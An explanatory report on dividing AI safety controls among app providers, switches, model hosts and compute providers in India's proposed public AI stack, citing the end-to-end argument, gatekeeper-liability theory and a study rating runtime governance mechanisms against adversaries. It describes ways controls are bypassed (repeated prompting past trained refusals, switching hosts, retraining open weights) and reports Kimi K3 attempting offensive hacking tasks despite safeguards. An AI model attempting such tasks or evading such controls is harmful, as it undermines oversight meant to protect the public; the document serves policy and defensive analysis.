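# Where safety controls should sit in a layered, interoperable public AI stack

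## The layers of a public AI stack and India's proposals for one

A public AI stack supplies artificial intelligence as shared infrastructure. A government, or a body it backs, pays for or organises the parts that every AI service needs, such as processors and a common method of connecting to models, and private companies compete to build products on top. It is called a stack because it consists of layers, each relying on the one beneath it. Each layer is a separate job that a different organisation can do.

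Much of the current thinking comes from India, which has built shared systems of this kind before. Aadhaar, its digital identity system, has enrolled 1.4 billion people. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, processes around 20 billion transactions a month. Both figures come from Civilsdaily's *The next DPI*, a digest for civil-service candidates. "DPI" stands for digital public infrastructure, the Indian term for open systems that the state builds or standardises and that companies build on. During 2026 a minister, a newspaper article and a company each put forward a "UPI for AI", but the term meant something different in each proposal.

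The differences matter most for safety. When one company trains a model, runs it and sells the chatbot, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen the answers, look for patterns of abuse and close the accounts of people who persist. An injured person also knows whom to sue. A layered stack spreads the same work over four or five organisations. Some have no direct contact with users, and others never see the text. A sensible way to divide the work starts with what each organisation handles.

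### One question, from the phone to the processors and back

Suppose a cotton farmer in Maharashtra asks an advice app, aloud in Marathi, how much of a certain pesticide to mix for a sprayer. The question is ordinary, but changing a few details could make it dangerous.

The app provider, the organisation whose product the farmer sees, gets the recording. It usually also has a phone number or a login, and perhaps a location. To turn the speech into text, it can run the software itself or send the recording to a service such as Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, which offers speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech in Indian languages. The app then adds standing instructions to the model (answer in simple Marathi, recommend only approved products), the earlier conversation, and maybe a page from an agriculture department's manual, so the farmer's sentence may be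 a small fraction of what the app sends on.

If the stack has a switch, the request goes there. A switch is a central service that routes requests from any app to any model host. It checks the key that identifies the app provider, looks up which model the app requested, finds a host that runs it and forwards the request. For billing, it can also count usage, which AI companies measure in tokens, small units of text that a model reads or generates.

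The model host is the organisation that runs the model and answers requests. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes how one Indian host, the start-up Sarvam AI, does this. A control plane takes in requests, routes them to suitable machines and adjusts capacity to demand. An inference engine then runs the trained model in two steps. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt, including any earlier conversation. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. A cache holds reusable prompt information so that the engine does not have to process the same context again. This saves time and money, but it also means that material derived from users' prompts can stay on the host's machines after the answer is sent.

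The compute provider sits below the host and owns or rents out the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Some hosts own their GPUs and do both jobs. Where the host rents, the compute provider assigns machines, meters the hours and bills the host. It doesn't need to read the farmer's question, but whoever controls a machine can often inspect its memory unless the hardware encrypts it.

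The answer then returns by the same route. The app provider can still shorten it, attach a warning or withhold it before a synthetic voice reads it out. The table shows each party's usual position.

| Party | Receives | Typically stores | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App provider | The farmer's voice, account details, perhaps a location | Conversation history, user records | Instructions to the model, added documents, choice of model, the answer as shown |
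| Switch operator | The app's identity, the model requested, and the text unless the app encrypts it for the host | Records of which app called which host, token counts | Which host gets the request, and whether it goes through |
| Model host | The full prompt and the answer, seldom the farmer's name | Logs, cached prompt material | The version of the model, its settings, any filter around it |
| Compute provider | A workload on rented machines | Usage and billing records | Whether the machines run, and for whom |
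| Model developer | Nothing, if another organisation runs the model | Its own training records | Future versions only |

Contracts and settings change these entries. An app provider can remove names before it sends anything, and a host can promise to keep no logs, but hosts do not always keep such promises. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (November 2026) that underground marketplaces now sell prompts, reasoning traces and responses taken from inference providers, reportedly for around $1,000 per terabyte. The datasets can expose access tokens for code repositories and the internet addresses of core banking systems. They also cite the security firm Dragos on providers that failed to honour settings for zero data retention. The article does not estimate how much data has leaked, so it is better evidence of the kind of exposure than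 of its frequency. This exposure is relevant to any plan that would have hosts keep more records for safety.

### Who trained the model and who runs it

The developer's row looks odd to anyone who knows AI through ChatGPT, where OpenAI both trains the model and controls how customers reach it. Different organisations can do these two jobs once a developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter is called an open-weight model. After the download, the developer has no technical role in how that copy is run or altered.

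Sarvam's hosting service, Token Factory, is a commercial example of the split. The company opened it to developers and enterprises in November 2026. According to Business Standard, its catalogue includes models from five developers: Sarvam 105B, two DeepSeek models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Sarvam hosts them all on GPUs in India and offers them through a single application programming interface (API), the set of conventions by which one program calls another. If the farmer's app uses Kimi, the Chinese firm that trained it, Moonshot AI, does not see the question and cannot intervene in the answer. Sarvam can intervene by swapping in an older version, training the model further, or adding or removing a filter in front of it.

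Sarvam AI also develops models. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* announced two that the company trained from scratch, entirely in India, on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission. Because Sarvam released the weights, any competitor can host the models, and a competitor's copy may behave differently from the original even though both might appear to an app under the same name.

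Sarvam's Token Factory drew criticism in India, mostly on patriotic grounds, for selling access to Chinese models. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) calls the company the "poster child" of India's push for AI suited to its own languages and cultures. The government denied any misuse of public support, saying that its aid had gone to developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate. Sarvam said that the platform ran on GPUs bought with private investment, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam thus develops models with public support and hosts models with private funding, so conditions attached to the public support do not automatically apply to its hosting.

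The quarrel also mixed up two separate concerns. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had complained, in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), that Indian users' queries leave the country and help train models abroad. Hosting a Chinese model in India addresses that complaint because the text can stay on Indian machines, but it doesn't remove any tendencies, gaps or refusals that the Chinese developer trained into the weights.

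Switzerland offers a non-commercial version of the same division, and a small working example of the layered arrangement that Indian writers propose for a whole country. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter versions, in September 2025. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project, gives the public access to Apertus and to models from other public institutions, using computing capacity that several partners contribute. The developer, the host and some of the compute providers are separate bodies, and the service's routing layer assigns each request to a partner's machines.

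### Carrying the traffic or only keeping the list

So far the farmer's request has gone through a switch, but the network could use a registry instead. A registry is a central list of approved members and their keys, which lets members send requests to each other directly. The difference is much like that between a telephone exchange and a telephone directory.

A registry works roughly as follows. A model host applies for membership, and the registry's operator checks the host and publishes its address along with a public key, a number that lets others verify the host's digital signature. The farmer's app looks up hosts that handle Marathi and gets back the address and the key. The app and host then contact each other, each proves that it holds the private key matching its registry entry, and the app sends the farmer's pesticide question directly to the host. The registry's operator may learn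 that the app looked up the host, but it never receives the question.

A switch gives its operator more safety controls than a registry does. The operator of a switch can stop a single request in transit, count how many requests an app sends in an hour, compare traffic across hosts and, if the text reaches it unencrypted, inspect what people ask. The operator of a registry can do none of this unless members send it reports. It mainly controls membership. It can refuse an applicant or remove a member, but removal works only if the other members check the current list before they connect. A switch also carries more risk. An outage at the switch stops everyone, and if the switch can read requests, a government or an intruder could monitor a nation's questions from one place.

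Labels are a poor guide to which design a proposal has in mind. A draft protocol for AI agents posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, defines a "registry" that may either act as a gateway for the calls themselves or simply give clients the information they need to call directly. In the terms used here the first is a switch and only the second is a registry. (Anyone may post such a draft, and posting does not make it a standard.)

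People sometimes use the same language to describe a thinner arrangement, a common format with no central service. Token Factory and many other hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API uses, so a programmer can often move an app between them by changing the address, the key and the model's name. This provides much of the convenience of a national interface but no central point from which anyone could enforce rules.

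### Three plans with nearly the same name

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, used the phrase "UPI of AI" on 17 February 2026. According to a PTI report carried by NewsDrum, he promised a "bouquet" of trusted solutions, tested for security and on other parameters, that small businesses, rural doctors and teachers could use and others could build on. The second phase of the IndiaAI Mission would offer them through a "UPI-type platform". This is closest to a catalogue of approved applications. Its safety measure is testing, which would happen before a product is listed, and nothing in the description requires users' later questions to pass through the platform.

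A day later, the minister's wording changed. Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports from the India AI Impact Summit that the framework would let multiple AI models "operate on a common structure". This sounds more like a shared interface than a set of finished applications. The two statements could describe two parts of one plan, or the plan may not have been settled yet.

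The Hindu's article of 31 July 2026, "The next DPI", proposes a more definite design, which the study digest Civilsdaily describes in detail. It argues that India cannot win a capital race to train the most advanced models, so it should drive down the cost of running them, as cheap mobile data once brought roughly 500 million Indians online. The plan combines subsidised computing power, open models and a Unified Intelligence Interface (UII), a gateway through which any application could call any model, sovereign or private, under shared standards for identity, consent, billing and safety. SuperKalam's *The next DPI* (2026), another study digest, adds a tier of free tokens for verified Indian start-ups and students, with commercial tiers for growing businesses.

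The UII is probably a switch, since apps call through it and it is modelled on UPI, which has a switch operated by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). Billing and free tokens also suggest a switch, because someone has to verify who qualifies and meter their use. But SuperKalam also describes the UII as a standardised interface that hides the complexity of different models, which a common format could do without a switch. Neither digest names an operator or gives a message format. They also don't explain what a shared safety standard would require, so "safety" could cover refusals, filters, monitoring or anything else.

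Under the plan, any model built with subsidised computing power or public datasets would also carry an open-weights licence. Combined with a gateway to any model, this could let several hosts offer different versions of the same Indian model, such as the developer's original release and a copy that refuses less often after further training. A standard that approved models by name would not distinguish between these versions.

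The company Avataar proposes a scheme with a similar name but a quite different design. Its *Unified AI Interface (UAI)* (2026) describes "protocol infrastructure, not platform", a decentralised network in which AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, discover one another's capabilities, validate trust and transact directly. The scheme includes "scoped authorization", which is permission limited to a stated purpose, and cryptographic receipts, which are signed records of each transaction. In the farmer's case, an agent in the advice app might look for a laboratory's agent that books soil tests, check its credentials, get permission to share the location of one field and make the booking, with no central service in between. Someone must still decide whose credentials count, so the network depends on a registry or an equivalent. A harmful exchange between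 two members in good standing would pass through no checkpoint.

Avataar's page presents the scheme as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The Mainstream's *India moves toward a "UPI for AI"* reports that Avataar's Sravanth Aluru and others presented the architecture, which the article calls the Unified AI Layer, to the prime minister. The two reports of Vaishnaw's February remarks do not mention Avataar, so it is unclear whether the minister's platform and Avataar's protocol are the same project.

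A fourth scheme is easily confused with these three. NPCI has been working on a protocol that would let AI agents make payments over UPI itself, which is different from building a system for AI modelled on payments. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the protocol was on hold in September 2026 while NPCI built safeguards, with attention to user protection and to liability when agents go rogue. NPCI wanted to settle those questions before letting agents make payments, even though it already had a working switch and years of experience running it.

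### What India has built by the end of 2026

The computing layer already exists and is fairly large. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. The PIB, the government's press office, said in December 2025 that the pool had reached 38,000 GPUs, against an initial target of 10,000. Civilsdaily gives a further target of 100,000. Private cloud companies supply the machines, and eligible start-ups and researchers pay about ₹65 per GPU-hour, well under a US dollar. The Mission covers up to 40% of an eligible user's costs, according to a February 2025 release from the National e-Governance Division. For companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, the subsidy is 100%, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

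Most of the committed subsidy has gone to builders of foundation models, who qualify for the higher rate. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals to these builders took ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, about 83%, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%. However, more than 60% of start-ups asking for access want GPUs to run models, an industry figure told Business Standard in the summer. The Mission currently funds mainly model developers, so its financial leverage is strongest over them and weaker over the hosts and app providers that would handle the farmer's question.

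Usage outside model-building seems small by comparison. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 9.3 million GPU-hours sanctioned for 237 projects. The full pool of 38,000 GPUs could deliver that in about ten days, so the figure probably leaves out the big training runs. Spending has also lagged the announcements. The government cut its estimate for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the year after, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

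The fourteen companies that won bids to supply GPUs to the Mission's pool were likely to offer capacity to global firms too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A rule in the Mission's supply contracts could therefore apply to subsidised work but not to the same company's other customers.

Parts of other layers exist. Bhashini handles speech and translation, and Sarvam hosts open-weight models for paying customers on its own terms. New Indian models continue to appear, most recently Chariot-1. On 26 November, IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported its launch under the Mission. No national switch or common registry connects these parts, and no shared rulebook, with binding terms that every member must accept to join, defines what a host such as Sarvam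 owes to an app or its users.

As far as public reporting shows, IndiaAI Mission 2.0, the phase that is supposed to deliver Vaishnaw's platform, had still only been promised in early December 2026. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* covered the minister's remarks on AI in early November and reported plans for AI applications in agriculture, health care and education, the opening of applications under a semiconductor programme, and a roadmap for an Indian-designed GPU.

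## What a layer needs before it can enforce a rule

A rulebook for India's stack could require any member to stop dangerous requests, but this would achieve little if the member could not recognise or block them. Suppose someone uses the cotton farmer's advice app to ask how much of the same pesticide would poison a neighbour's well. Five conditions determine whether an organisation in the stack can enforce a rule against that question.

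A layer has to see the facts relevant to the rule it enforces. Enforcing a ban on help with poisoning requires the text of the question, while enforcing a cap on an app's daily requests requires only a count. The layer also has to understand the context, since a question about lethal doses is routine from a vet but alarming from someone who has just been complaining about a neighbour.

The organisation needs the power to stop an act before it causes harm. Reading the records a week later may help the police, but by then the user already has the answer. The organisation also needs to know who is acting, because otherwise a person who loses one account can open another. And the user must have no easy way around the control. If another app will send the same question to the same model, a refusal delays a determined person by only a few minutes.

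The table applies these conditions to four layers, assuming a network with a switch and an open-weight model.

| Layer | Sees the facts | Understands the context | Can stop the act | Knows who is acting | Hard to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App provider | Yes: it has the question, the history and the answer | Mostly: it knows what the app is for and who uses it | Yes: it can hold back the question or the answer | Usually: it has a login or phone number | No: users can change apps, and a provider can drop its own check |
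| Switch | Partly: it always sees the app, model and volume, but the text only if unencrypted | Little: it serves every kind of app and must guess the purpose | Yes: it can decline to forward a request | Partly: it knows the app, but the user only if the app passes on an identifier | Partly: members cannot avoid it if hosts accept no other traffic, but outsiders can |
| Model host | Yes: it needs readable text to run the model | Partly: it has the conversation and the app's instructions, but not the user's situation | Yes: it can refuse or cut an answer short | Partly: it knows its customer, seldom the user | No: another host can run the same weights |
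| Compute provider | Little: it sees machines, hours and perhaps memory | No: farm advice and poisoning advice look alike as workloads | Crudely: it can shut a machine down for everyone | Partly: it knows the host that rents from it | Partly: large models need many processors, but other suppliers have them |

No layer does well on every requirement. The app provider is best placed to tell the farmer from the would-be poisoner, but it is the easiest to replace, and a careless or dishonest provider can leave out the check. The compute provider is harder to do without, but it cannot tell them apart.

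The host's entry under identity depends on how the network's designers build the switch. If requests reach the host under the switch's own key, the host knows less about its customers than it would if apps connected directly, and it can't cut off one bad app without cutting off the rest. A rulebook that requires hosts to act against apps would also have to require the switch to pass on each app's identity.

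The table leaves out the model's developer and the registry operator because neither sees the question. However, refusals the developer trained into the weights may still take effect.

### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers have long faced a similar choice. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which functions a communication network should perform and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The reasoning goes like this:

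1. The application's needs define success. The copy on the second computer's disk must match the original, and delivering every packet correctly is only part of that.
2. Some failures happen where the network cannot detect them. The paper lists faulty disks, software mistakes, processor or memory errors, losses in the network and crashes. A perfect network would eliminate only the network losses.
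3. The application must therefore check the result itself. The receiving program reads the file back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and returns it for comparison. If the numbers differ, the program can try again.
4. Once the application does this, a more reliable network doesn't make the final copy any more correct. It only reduces the number of retries.

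Saltzer and colleagues generalise from this that some functions work fully and correctly only with the help of the application at the endpoints, which has information the network lacks. The network can provide only an incomplete version of these functions on its own.

A network at MIT checked each packet as it travelled between gateways, the machines that joined local networks, so programmers assumed that their transfers were reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was stored inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings. An app provider could make the same mistake by dropping its own safety check because it assumed that a filter at the switch was enough.

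Lower layers can still provide partial help. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 almost never does. Even imperfect error correction inside the network avoids many retries. Saltzer and colleagues treat how much to include as an engineering trade-off. Every application bears the overhead of a function in a shared layer, including those that don't need it, and the shared layer may do the job less efficiently because it has less information.

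Much of what makes an advice app safe fits this pattern. The correct dose depends on the crop, the product's concentration and the size of the sprayer, and the app's synthetic voice can still garble the number. The switch and the host finish processing before the farmer hears the answer, so neither can catch that error. A central filter that blocked plainly lethal quantities would be useful, but the app would still need its own check.

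The file-transfer analogy is weaker for deliberate misuse. No test can show whether an answer is harmful the way a checksum shows whether a copy is correct, so even the app provider's check will be incomplete. Both computers in a file transfer are also designed to copy the file correctly, while a poisoner tries to make the check fail.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and say that designers must identify the ends carefully. They compare a phone call with a recorded voice message. A listener on a live call can ask the speaker to repeat a lost word, so the network should avoid delay even if some accuracy is lost. Accuracy matters more for a recording because the listener cannot ask. The ends of an AI service similarly depend on the rule. If the rule is meant to ensure accurate advice, the farmer is a sensible endpoint who can ask again if a number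 sounds wrong. If it is meant to prevent poisoning, the user is the adversary, and the nearest reliable end may be the app provider or, if the provider is complicit, the host.

### One point, every request, one rule

The 1984 paper also contains an argument for central control. It recommends that applications encrypt their own messages, because a network that did it for them would have to hold the keys and would still expose the text at the final step. But it allows that a network might also encrypt all traffic automatically, as a "firewall" against a misbehaving user or program that leaks information. The designer cannot leave that protection to the ends, since a user or program there may be the source of the leak.

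Later writers gave this exception more weight. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, makes trust a criterion for deciding where to put a function. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark himself returned to the subject in 2000 and recognised that the internet had filled with users who might not have others' interests at heart.

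The case for central enforcement is simple if the switch can read requests. All traffic on the network passes through the switch, so one operator can apply one rule to all of it. The poisoner gains nothing by moving to an app or host with weaker controls, and the operator can correct a bad rule once instead of waiting for every provider to update.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use and judged which would be primary levers in four settings. Ten were primary levers for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for a national regulator, five for agreements between countries and one for voluntary action by industry. The platforms scored highest because they can see and act on every request that passes through them, whichever company made the model.

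Ansari also documents how much filtering varies when each company designs its own. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Google lets customers choose among five thresholds for each of four kinds of harm. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers must call separately, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. An app that uses several of these suppliers works under several sets of rules, but a filter at the switch could at least apply the same minimum rules across them. Google's cloud already adds a filter of this kind when customers send images to Anthropic's models, checking for suspected child sexual abuse material in addition to Anthropic's own filtering.

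However, the platforms in Ansari's comparison receive requests, as a switch does, and also provide the environments in which models and agents run. A gateway that only forwards requests cannot control an agent's working environment, so it lacks some of the ten levers. It also cannot filter text that apps encrypt for the host. The finding therefore supports controls at a host with a large catalogue, such as Sarvam's Token Factory, at least as strongly as at a national switch.

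Central control also stops at the edge of the network. Ansari points out that a model on a customer's own hardware passes through no platform. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes a similar limit that copyright owners met with file-sharing. Newer programs had no central service for a court to shut down, and the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster had no practical effect on the spread of such software. A switch operator likewise cannot control someone who downloads an open-weight model and has a computer powerful enough to run it.

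Within the network, the danger is too much power. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article about regulators requiring some firms to inspect and punish others through their contracts, warns that a badly designed scheme creates "unaccountable authority". If one host blocks an app by mistake, the developer can try another host, but if the switch blocks it, the developer has no alternative on the network. A switch operator with a filter would therefore need an appeals process from the start.

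### Two tests for assigning the duty

Being able to stop a harm doesn't by itself justify a legal duty to stop it. Legal scholars have developed two tests that help decide when such a duty is justified, one about gatekeepers and the other about the cost of accidents.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. The usual examples are accountants and lawyers, who can withhold their services from a fraudulent client. Zittrain quotes Kraakman's four conditions, which distinguish the host from the switch fairly well.

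The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. An anonymous user who wants to poison a well may meet this condition. An app provider that gives careless farming advice probably doesn't, because a regulator can find and fine it. The layer's operator must also lack adequate private incentives to act as a gatekeeper. A host earns money on every token, including the poisoner's, though it has some reason to fear a scandal. A public switch operator loses less by turning one app away, but it may still want to report rising traffic.

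Kraakman also requires that the gatekeeper can and will prevent misconduct reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or what alternatives the market offers them. The host of an open-weight model does badly on this condition because a rival can offer the same weights without its filter. A switch does better only if the rivals are all members of its network.

The remaining condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. The host already has readable text. The switch operator might first have to make apps expose their text, and would then examine questions from clinics and banks as well as farms. Kraakman also counts the burden on innocent third parties. A faulty filter at the switch affects every app in the country that relies on it, rather than inconveniencing only one host's customers.

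The host is usually the better gatekeeper for rules about content, even though it is easy to bypass. The switch is better for rules it can enforce without reading content, such as a ban on an app that has broken the terms. In Kraakman's terms, a switch can serve well as a "bouncer", which turns people away on simple grounds. The app provider comes closest to a "chaperone", which supervises someone through a long and close relationship. Any layer that sees enough could be a "whistleblower", which reports to the authorities. Zittrain doubts that online services make good chaperones, because a message board operator would have to understand everything people post and judge whether it is true. A switch operator would have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

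Even a party that meets Kraakman's conditions may be the wrong one to penalise. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with direct liability for the wrongdoers and their firms, it deters misconduct at lower cost than other arrangements. Before penalising such a party, policymakers would have to show that penalties on users and app providers were not enough.

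The cost-of-accidents test comes from *The Costs of Accidents*, Guido Calabresi's book on tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, the aim is to minimise the combined costs of injuries, prevention, loss spreading, and administration.

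To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose that misuse through a network causes ₹100 crore of harm a year. Filters at the hosts cost ₹20 crore and prevent ₹60 crore of the harm, so the remaining harm and the filters together cost ₹60 crore. One filter at the switch costs ₹5 crore and prevents ₹50 crore, for a total of ₹55 crore. The switch is therefore the cheaper avoider if both options block the same amount of legitimate work. If the switch's filter blocks ₹15 crore more of it than the hosts' filters do, its total rises to ₹70 crore and filtering at the hosts is cheaper. The result depends on error rates, which only trials with real traffic could supply.

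The other costs may favour someone else again. A switch that every member helps to fund could spread a large loss more easily than a small host could, and a victim might find one operator easier to pursue than a chain of companies. (Who actually pays under existing law is a separate matter.)

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that Calabresi's rule may fail to produce the cheapest prevention when two parties, such as the host and the switch, could each have prevented the same harm. If neither party can observe the other's costs, neither can work out which of them a court will hold responsible. A host that doesn't know how well the switch filters is in this position. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, which studies the several professional firms that oversee a typical business transaction, finds that one gatekeeper's ability to deter fraud can depend on the others, and that splitting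 the work leaves gaps. It suggests compelling gatekeepers to cooperate. In an AI stack, the rulebook could do this by assigning each check to a named party and requiring that party to tell the others what the check does and doesn't cover.

### How well existing controls hold up

Assigning a duty to a layer also assumes that the tools to carry it out exist. Of the papers covered here, Ansari's, published in September 2026, is the broadest attempt to find out whether they do. Ansari started with 27 candidate mechanisms, kept those supported by at least one academic source and one vendor source, and merged those that overlapped, which left 20. A documented gap in a vendor's products could count as vendor support. Six of the 20 mechanisms monitor what a system does, seven verify that the evidence about its behavior is true, and seven enforce limits.

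Ansari then rated each mechanism for readiness, using documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI captured in May 2026. Fifteen, including usage metering, filters and rate limits, received the top rating, "currently deployable", which means a major provider already uses the commercial technology behind the mechanism. Two more need a few years of integration work. Another two, including cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, need research. The last, monitoring the energy use of each request for governance purposes, is speculative.

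A product can be in wide use and still fail against a capable opponent, so Ansari also rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability, up to that of a state, with four roles:

- the developer who trained the model
- the deployer who runs it or builds it into a service
- the user
- the fine-tuner who retrains it to change its behaviour

Each of the 240 resulting ratings is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

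Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user, and three against a state-level user. Against deployers at the same three levels, the counts are nine, two and zero. Only 38 of the 240 ratings are adequate, and 22 of those concern users.

No mechanism is adequate against a state-level deployer, which can run models on its own machines, beyond the meters and filters of any commercial platform. Mechanisms therefore fail the bypass condition almost by definition, though three keep partial value: attestation by secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. For an Indian stack, the figures for weaker deployers may matter more. A small host that quietly removes a filter to save money is much closer to the low-capability deployer, against which nine mechanisms are adequate.

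These numbers are expert judgements, mostly one expert's. An engineer who had not previously been involved in the paper independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the engineer rated the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements were penalised lightly and 0.53 when all disagreements were treated alike. With only seven items, a single changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. More importantly, the engineer did not rate any mechanism against the adversaries, so the thirteen and the zero rest on Ansari's judgement alone.

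Ansari also did not test the controls by attacking them. The ratings draw on vendors' documentation, which Ansari searched by keyword rather than reading in full; Amazon's guide alone runs to about 4,800 pages. Where vendors' designs differ, the adversary ratings generally assume the strongest one, and they count unreleased products in favor of a few unfinished mechanisms. Thirteen is therefore closer to what a regulator could get by requiring the best version of every control than to what a user would find today at an Indian host running an open-weight model with a filter the host chose.

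## Refusals trained into the model, and who can change them

If the developer of an open-weight model trained it to refuse dangerous requests, the model already has one safety control when it reaches a host such as Sarvam. It will show some resistance to the question about poisoning a neighbour's well, even if neither the host nor the app provider has added any safety controls.

### How training produces a refusal

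A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. At this stage it does not refuse consistently. It may follow the question about the well with an answer, more questions or the next paragraph of a crime novel, depending on what followed similar passages in its training data.

The developer then trains the model further on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write the replies the developer wants. One example might pair the well question with a short refusal, and another might pair the cotton farmer's question about a sprayer with a reply that gives a useful dose. The training program adjusts the weights to make each example reply more probable. It does this by reducing −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the example reply y given the prompt x.

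Preference training usually follows. The model generates several replies to one prompt, and human raters or a second model use written guidelines to pick the best one. Further training makes similar replies more likely. The guidelines have to penalise needless refusals as well as dangerous answers. Otherwise the process would favour a model that refuses whenever a prompt mentions poison, even when a cotton farmer is asking how to use a pesticide safely.

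A trained refusal is therefore a tendency rather than a fixed rule. Suppose a model refuses the well question 99% of the time. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The weights keep no record of the attempts, but the app provider, the host or the switch operator could count them.

Other controls can look much like a trained refusal to the person asking, but they differ in who can change them and in what happens when someone downloads the model.

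| Control | What happens to the well question | Who can change the control | What a download does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model reads it and generates a reply that declines | Anyone able to retrain the weights | The refusal goes with the copy |
| Filter | A separate program blocks the question or the answer | Whoever runs that program | The filter stays behind |
| Denied account | It never reaches the model | Whoever issues the accounts | The account system stays behind |
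| Capability never learned | The model attempts an answer and gets it wrong | Anyone able to retrain the weights | The gap goes with the copy |

### Kimi's missing training data and Claude's two versions

In the autumn of 2026, two developers limited dangerous hacking skills without relying on trained refusals alone.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why a developer might want additional safeguards. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers gave the model offensive hacking tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. Its limited skill held it back. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

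Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%.

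Removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data did not prevent most of its gain in hacking skill. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to the Kimi launch post, and it improved at coding in general. Its hacking score still rose 47.7 points above K3's, and the removed material would have added only another 9.5. This is probably because exploiting a flaw in a program takes many of the same abilities as fixing one. Removing data should work better for knowledge that models don't also learn from ordinary work.

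Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. On the same test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, which the uncut version of Moonshot's model would have beaten but the released version does not. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes this part of the announcement as unusually frank for a model launch. Moonshot had to decide before release because it cannot recall the weights now that they are on the download site Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their arrival there in early November.

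Anthropic kept its model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities but restricted who can use them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

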